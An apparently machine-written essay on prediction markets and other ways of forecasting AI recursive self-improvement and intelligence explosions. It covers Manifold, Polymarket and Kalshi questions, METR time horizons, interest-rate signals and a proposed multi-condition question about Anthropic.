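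Some questions have nearly all of these problems. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* resolves YES if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before a second one appears. The deadline is 2300, and the creator decides the outcome, if they are still around. The question stood at 64% in April 2025, with 18 traders. Traders holding YES can collect only if Manifold still pays out mana after an AI has become more powerful than any single government.

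### Bets paid up front

One way to bet on the end of the world is for the skeptic to pay first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes how Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface. His *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a second bet with the same deadline, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and owes $500 if the world survives. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet, in which Colbourn received €10,000 and must repay it with a gain if people are still alive at the end of 2027.

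A pessimist who wins a bet on doom will not be alive to collect, and paying them up front solves this by letting them spend the money beforehand. The terms also look easy to interpret. Yudkowsky gets $100 for certain and repays $200 only if the world survives, so his side of the bet seems favourable to anyone who puts the chance of doom above 50%.

That interpretation leaves out the value of having money for 13 years. Doubling in that time is a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, so the bet amounts to a loan at 5.5% that doom would cancel. Doom would cancel a bank loan too, so anyone able to borrow at 5% after inflation would do better at a bank, however likely they thought doom was. Similarly, if Caplan's savings would otherwise have earned 5%, the bet was a good investment at any probability of doom, as long as Yudkowsky pays. The terms are therefore as much evidence of access to credit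 as of beliefs.

This method would also be hard to turn into a market. The skeptic has to trust the pessimist to have the money in 2030, and a platform can't hold it as security because the pessimist is meant to be able to spend it. Up-front bets therefore depend on personal reputation and don't produce a public price that others can trade against.

Bets in which the skeptic pays first could be useful for questions about an intelligence explosion. A skeptic could pay a believer now, and the believer would repay a larger sum if there had been no explosion by 2040. The believer wouldn't have to worry about dying, money losing its value or a platform closing before the payout, though the skeptic would still have to wait until 2040 to be repaid.

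### Betting on something earlier

Question writers can instead choose an event that should come before an explosion, while people and platforms are still there to settle the question. This shortens the wait and brings *v* closer to 1, but readers then have to derive a forecast of the explosion from the price.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 30%, and thinks a certain warning sign would appear in 80% of the cases where an explosion was coming and 20% of the cases where it wasn't. The chance of seeing the sign is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. If it appears, the chance of an explosion rises to 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%. Two people could agree on a price of 38% for a contract on the sign and still have very different expectations about the explosion, because they disagree about what the sign means.

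### Paying before anyone knows the answer

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying forecasters without waiting for the event. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last forecast then takes the place of the true answer, because the last forecaster has seen the most information.

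Each person earns a payment for improving on the forecast before theirs, as measured against the last one. If the previous forecast was *p*, the new one is *x* and the last one is *z*, the payment is proportional to

*z* ln(*x* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *z*) ln((1 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *p*)).

Suppose someone raises the forecast from 20% to 30%. If the market ends at 40%, they earn 0.08 units, and if it ends at 15%, they lose 0.05.

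A forecaster could most obviously cheat by giving a false forecast and hoping that it misleads whoever comes last. To prevent this, the market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee instead. Several people with their own information then come between every other forecaster and the final forecast, and their information should outweigh one false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough people in between, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but forecasters earn nothing in it.

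A market like this on recursive self-improvement could pay out within months, which would deal with all four payout problems. It would also suit the subject, because later forecasters are better informed as companies publish new system cards and research.

Its assumptions are much harder to satisfy. The proof requires everyone to start from the same probabilities and update them perfectly, and each person's information must be independent of the others' given the true answer. People don't even agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also raises the concern that traders must not care about the outcome and that their forecasts must not affect it. An employee of an AI company might care a lot. The paper calls the last trader "extremely powerful". If 5 of 100 forecasters want to push the number up, and the order is random, there is a 5% chance that one of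 them goes last and sets the answer for everybody.

There is also little evidence from practice that self-resolving markets work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications took far longer than expected, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, which later proved to have predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had believed they were in an ordinary market, so their success doesn't show that they would have done as well in a self-resolving one. According to the review, a market settled by its own final price is a bubble, since nothing outside the market ties the price to reality. The random ending and flat fees make manipulation harder, but forecasters who expect later ones to share a popular mistake still earn more by repeating it than by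 correcting it.

### Reading forecasts from interest rates

Another approach is to infer the forecast from existing markets. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders have to offer savers a higher rate. A common textbook formula puts the real rate at roughly

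impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *θ* × growth in consumption,

where *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With 1% for impatience, *θ* = 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 15%, it would be 16%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% with ordinary growth would make it 8%.

In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that financial markets were badly underestimating its likelihood.

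Bond markets avoid most of the payout problems. An investor who expects an intelligence explosion can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors come to expect one too, possibly years before it happens. These markets are also too large for a few enthusiasts to set the price.

The link between AI and interest rates is the weak point. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing", so transformative AI need not raise rates. For example, someone who expects AI to produce expensive treatments that add decades of healthy life might save more now to afford them. The argument about extinction is also open to doubt, because people who fear it may plan for the futures in which they survive, the only ones where savings matter.

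Maresca reaches the same conclusion as Chow and colleagues using a model in which households compete for AI labour. Households want to keep their money until the AI is invented, so borrowers have to pay them more to lend it. One-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. High rates could therefore mean that people expect abundance, extinction or competition for ownership. Government borrowing can also raise rates, so high rates may have nothing to do with AI.

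## What the prices show, and what more measurable questions miss

Traders priced the GPT-5 question at 16% in February 2026, which reflects both the chance they gave GPT-5 of improving itself and how they expected the resolver to judge the evidence. A trader would arrive at 16% by putting the chance of self-improvement at 20% and expecting the resolver to recognise 60% of real self-improvement loops and wrongly accept 5% of false ones. A trader who put the chance at 5% would reach the same price by expecting the same 60% recognition but about 14% wrong acceptance (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.137).

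The two traders agree on the price but would draw different conclusions from a YES. The trader who started at a 20% chance that GPT-5 can really improve itself would move to 75% (0.12 ÷ 0.16), while the one who started at 5% would move to only 19% (0.03 ÷ 0.16).

The price is even harder to interpret when a question might resolve N/A, because it reflects only the chance of YES if the question resolves YES or NO. If a trader thinks the GPT-5 question has a 50% chance of resolving N/A, a price of 16% means only an 8% chance of YES.

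### Comparing the prices

The table lists the latest known prices of Manifold's main questions on self-improvement and intelligence explosions. OpenAI has since reported the High rating that one of the questions is about.

| Question | Deadline | Price | Traders | Resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 capable of recursive self-improvement | When someone can evaluate it | 16% (7 February 2026) | 190 | Creator, who has offered to use a third party |
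| Three self-improvement cycles | Several, up to December 2035 | 12% before October 2026, 89% before December 2035 (25 March 2026) | 2 | Manifold |
| Major self-improving AI policy | Before 2028 | 74% (25 March 2026) | 12 in April 2025 | Creator |
| AI better than humans at AI research | Several, up to 2050 | 60% before 2030, 84% before 2040 (25 March 2026) | 44 | Creator |
| OpenAI reports a High rating | Several, up to 2030 | 31% before H1 2027 (13 December 2025) | 3 | Creator, following OpenAI's report |
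| Intelligence explosion | Before 2035 | 78% (October 2025) | 15 | Creator |
| Software intelligence explosion | Before 2040 | 66% (7 February 2026) | 7 | Creator or an appointed successor |
| Hardware intelligence explosion | Before 2040 | 27% (7 February 2026) | 2 | Creator or a designated resolver |
| Superexponential explosion | Before 2040 | 48% (15 December 2025) | 1 | Creator |

Deadlines explain the gaps within a single question, such as the rise from 60% to 84% for AI research, because nothing else in the wording changes. Dulaman wrote the software and hardware questions with the same deadline, and both prices are from the same day. The gap between those prices most likely comes from the wording, which sets the same hundredfold threshold for both even though a hundredfold gain is much harder to get from chips.

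The deadlines can't explain why the price is 78% for an explosion before 2035 but 66% for a software explosion before 2040, since five more years should raise the price. Stricter wording could explain the gap, because Dulaman's question also requires proof that AI drove the gains. But a 12-point difference may not be meaningful in markets this small. In January 2025, the question about 2035 stood at 59%, with 12 traders and a trading volume of Ṁ560, according to Manifold. By October, the price had risen 19 points to 78%, with three more traders and about Ṁ125 in additional trading, which brought the volume to Ṁ685.

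Most of the trading on the GPT-5 question is old, although its volume of Ṁ80,000 and steady price make it look much more solid. The volume was already Ṁ78,000 in Manifold's figures for November 2024, so the release of GPT-5 prompted very little betting. The price hardly moved in fifteen months, perhaps mainly because few people were still trying to change it.

Prices on these sites are accurate on average. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in which events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The study also found consistent over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas. Its results don't show how far to trust the prices in the table, because it compared forecasts with official outcomes, which on these questions may differ from what really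 happened. An average over a million questions also reveals little about the accuracy of a single question with seven traders.

### Betting on a leaderboard

The real-money sites mostly avoid the problem of judgement by asking about published rankings. Every month, Polymarket asks which company has the best AI model and Kalshi asks which model is best. Both use Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by having users compare their answers.

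The rules leave almost no room for interpretation. For the December 2026 markets, Kalshi checks the leaderboard on 31 December at 10 a.m. Eastern Time and Polymarket checks it at noon, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). If two companies tie on every measure, Polymarket picks the winner by alphabetical order.

This suits a company that handles real money, because there is less to dispute when nobody has to decide what "best" means. Traders get paid within weeks instead of waiting until 2040, and a new market can open every month. Polymarket's version drew $36.3 million in December 2025, while Dulaman's software question had a volume of Ṁ187.

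Even so, the two sites can give different answers. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but every Kalshi contract resolved No because none of the three models Kalshi had listed came first.

A ranking is a poor test for a feedback loop because it only compares models with each other. If every company's models began improving ten times as fast, the same company could stay in first place. The winning margin can also be small. On 24 November, DeFi Rate listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,539 points and its Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,528. On a chess-style rating scale like Arena's, an 11-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer only about 51.6% of the time.

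Arena also ranks only models that the public can use. Anthropic won every month on Polymarket from February to September 2026, then lost to Google in October. A trader who followed only the leaderboard would have seen Anthropic fall behind in the same month that METR assessed Anthropic's research as moving at about twice its earlier pace.

### Betting on time horizons

METR's time horizons are more relevant to recursive self-improvement because they measure how difficult a task AI can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI agent attempt each one several times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that chance is 50%.

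In February 2026, the 30 traders on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance that the longest horizon would pass 20 hours that year, and a 14% chance that it would pass 40. By June, the 248 traders on another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, put the chance of passing 20 hours at 96%. Between those dates, METR had added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the traders in June were nearly certain of a result that METR would consider unreliable.

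METR fixed part of this in November by adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, so whether the option that traders had put at 14% resolves "yes" may depend on the exact figure.

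METR's estimate of a model's time horizon can change even if the model stays the same. In March, METR (2026) explained that a correction to its statistical method had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower an estimate of 24 hours to 19.2, below the 20-hour threshold. New tasks can also arrive too late for a question. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* was due to close on 31 October, about three weeks before METR published its new results.

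The question writers anticipated some of these problems. The question about August can resolve N/A on Manifold if METR stops publishing a main result and changes its tasks too much for the new figures to be compared with the old. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* instead accepts a new set of tasks if it is a clear successor, and names the forecaster Eli Lifland as the final judge. It also requires that the AI's computing power cost no more than a person's wages for the same task.

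An N/A clause doesn't show how likely a market is to resolve N/A. One trader on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* wrote, "At this point, I'd bet on n/a", but traders can't bet on that outcome in this market.

The time horizon also leaves out much of what a self-improvement loop would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse when METR tested them in November on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. An AI might therefore finish a week's worth of programming but be unable to choose what to research next. Epoch AI found a similar gap with its own index of capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks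 from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

METR doesn't promise to test every model, and it publishes time horizons only for models the public can use. If a company kept its best model for its own research, these questions would miss it.

### Betting on a scenario

Metaculus takes another approach in its series on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced the series, which splits the scenario into milestones in AI capability, international competition and government oversight. Forecasters can therefore see whether events are following the scenario well before any explosion.

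Forecasts for separate milestones don't determine the probability of the whole scenario. If five milestones each have a 60% chance, the chance of all five is 60% if they always occur together but only 8% if they are independent.

A milestone can also leave out the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* asks about coding ability by January 2027. Its creator clarified that an AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work, except work specific to AI research. An AI could therefore meet this very demanding test without being able to do the research needed to improve AI itself.

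### Easy to resolve or close to the idea

Each yardstick can move when there is no feedback loop, and stay still when there is one.

| Yardstick | What could move it without a loop | How it could miss a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ranking | A company releases a model that users like slightly more | The company was already first, or keeps its best model to itself |
| METR time horizon | People train models on longer programming tasks | METR doesn't test the model |
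| *AI 2027* milestones | AI replaces programmers but not AI researchers | The loop develops differently from the scenario |
| OpenAI's High rating | AI becomes a very good assistant | OpenAI reports late, or the loop is at another company |

All of these loops could count under questions that stay closer to the idea, like MalachiteEagle's and Dulaman's, but those questions depend far more on the resolver's judgment.

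None of the yardsticks measures how long each trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, calls this the *generation time* and argues that it is pivotal but neglected. Suppose each trip makes AI 1.5 times as capable. If a trip takes six months, capability grows 2.25-fold in a year. At three months it grows about 5-fold, and at one month about 130-fold. A benchmark can show the 5-fold growth, but not whether it came from three-month trips with 1.5-fold gains or six-month trips with 2.25-fold gains.

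Even an easily measured question can fail if its data source disappears. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues tested a system that writes forecasting questions automatically. A human checker reviewed a sample of 100 questions and found three that should have been annulled, all because the data were unavailable. The researchers put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Their own questions ran for only a few months. Over 13 years, a source with a 3% chance of disappearing each year would have about a 33% chance of disappearing.

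Forecasters could also avoid the trade-off by not resolving the question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a user can ask such a system what they really want to know, without writing criteria that traders will try to exploit. But nobody can score the answer. These systems earned their record on questions that resolved, and Alexander lists as an open problem how well their skill carries over to other kinds of question.

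### A better question

A question could combine several indicators, so that no single one decides the outcome. It would also help to ask about one company at a time. One version might be: "Will AI drive a self-reinforcing speedup of AI research at Anthropic by 31 December 2028?" It would use four conditions:

- Cause: an outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data attributes more than half of a speedup in its research to AI, as opposed to extra computing power or staff.
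- Repetition: in randomised trials, each of two successive models helps researchers work at least 1.5 times as fast as the model before it. Anthropic must have used each model to help develop the next, and the second must not have taken longer to develop than the first.
- Pace: for at least a year, Anthropic's models improve three times as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.
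- Share: AI leads at least half of Anthropic's research tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation.

A YES would require cause, repetition and at least one of the other two criteria. Cause and repetition are both required because together they make up the feedback loop.

Anthropic's safety policy has a similar test of cause and pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has already crossed it. A question with a twofold threshold might therefore be out of date when it opened. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on questions about a threefold increase, which it thought might indicate truly transformative effects on research.

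METR has also piloted a trial that could test repetition. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help them. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. One such result would satisfy half of the repetition condition. But the pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so the question should require several tasks, including some that depend on judgement.

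Requiring all four conditions would be stricter but would miss more real loops. Suppose each condition independently has an 85% chance of being met if there is a loop and a 20% chance if there isn't.

| Rule | Recognises a real loop | Mistaken YES |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 52% | 0.2% |
| Cause, repetition and one other | 71% | 1.4% |
| Any three conditions | 89% | 2.7% |

The true error rates would be higher, because the conditions rely on some of the same data and can go wrong together.

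A panel of three would decide by majority vote whether the conditions had been met. It could consist of Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026); Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued against worrying about superintelligence soon; and Tom Davidson, who thinks the loop may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion. Before anyone placed a bet, the question's creator would need to get their agreement and name two substitutes. None of them could bet on the question. There is some precedent for choosing a judge by expertise. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) adapted several Manifold questions and named the mathematician Daniel Litt to judge two forecasts about mathematical research.

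The question would resolve N/A if no outside evaluator had access to Anthropic's internal data in 2027 or 2028, or if fewer than two panel members could serve. Otherwise, weak or mixed evidence would mean NO. Evidence could arrive until the end of June 2029 if it concerned events before the deadline. On Manifold, the creator would have to arrange the N/A rule with staff in advance, so Metaculus might suit the question better.

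Suppose, as an example of a false alarm, that Anthropic fixes a problem in its training methods, applies two years of human research at once and buys far more chips. Its models improve three times as fast for a year, and AI leads most of the research tasks. This meets the conditions for both pace and share, and a question based on a benchmark could easily resolve YES. This question resolves NO because AI didn't cause most of the speedup. If AI did cause it, but only as a one-time gain, the next trial should show little further gain, and the question would still resolve NO.

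A hidden success is harder to handle, and something close to one may already have happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access. The extra six months for evidence would cover a delay like that, but they wouldn't help if Anthropic stopped granting access.

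Suppose a trader puts the chance of a loop at 30%, and expects Anthropic to allow an assessment in 50% of cases with a loop and 80% of cases without one. With the error rates in the table, the chance of YES is about 11% and of N/A 29%, so the fair price is 16% (0.114 ÷ 0.71). That is still well below the trader's 30%, although a YES would now mean a 93% chance that the loop was real.

Traders should therefore have a separate market on whether the question will resolve N/A. In this example, an N/A would raise the trader's estimate of a loop from 30% to 52%, because Anthropic is more likely to refuse access if it has a loop.
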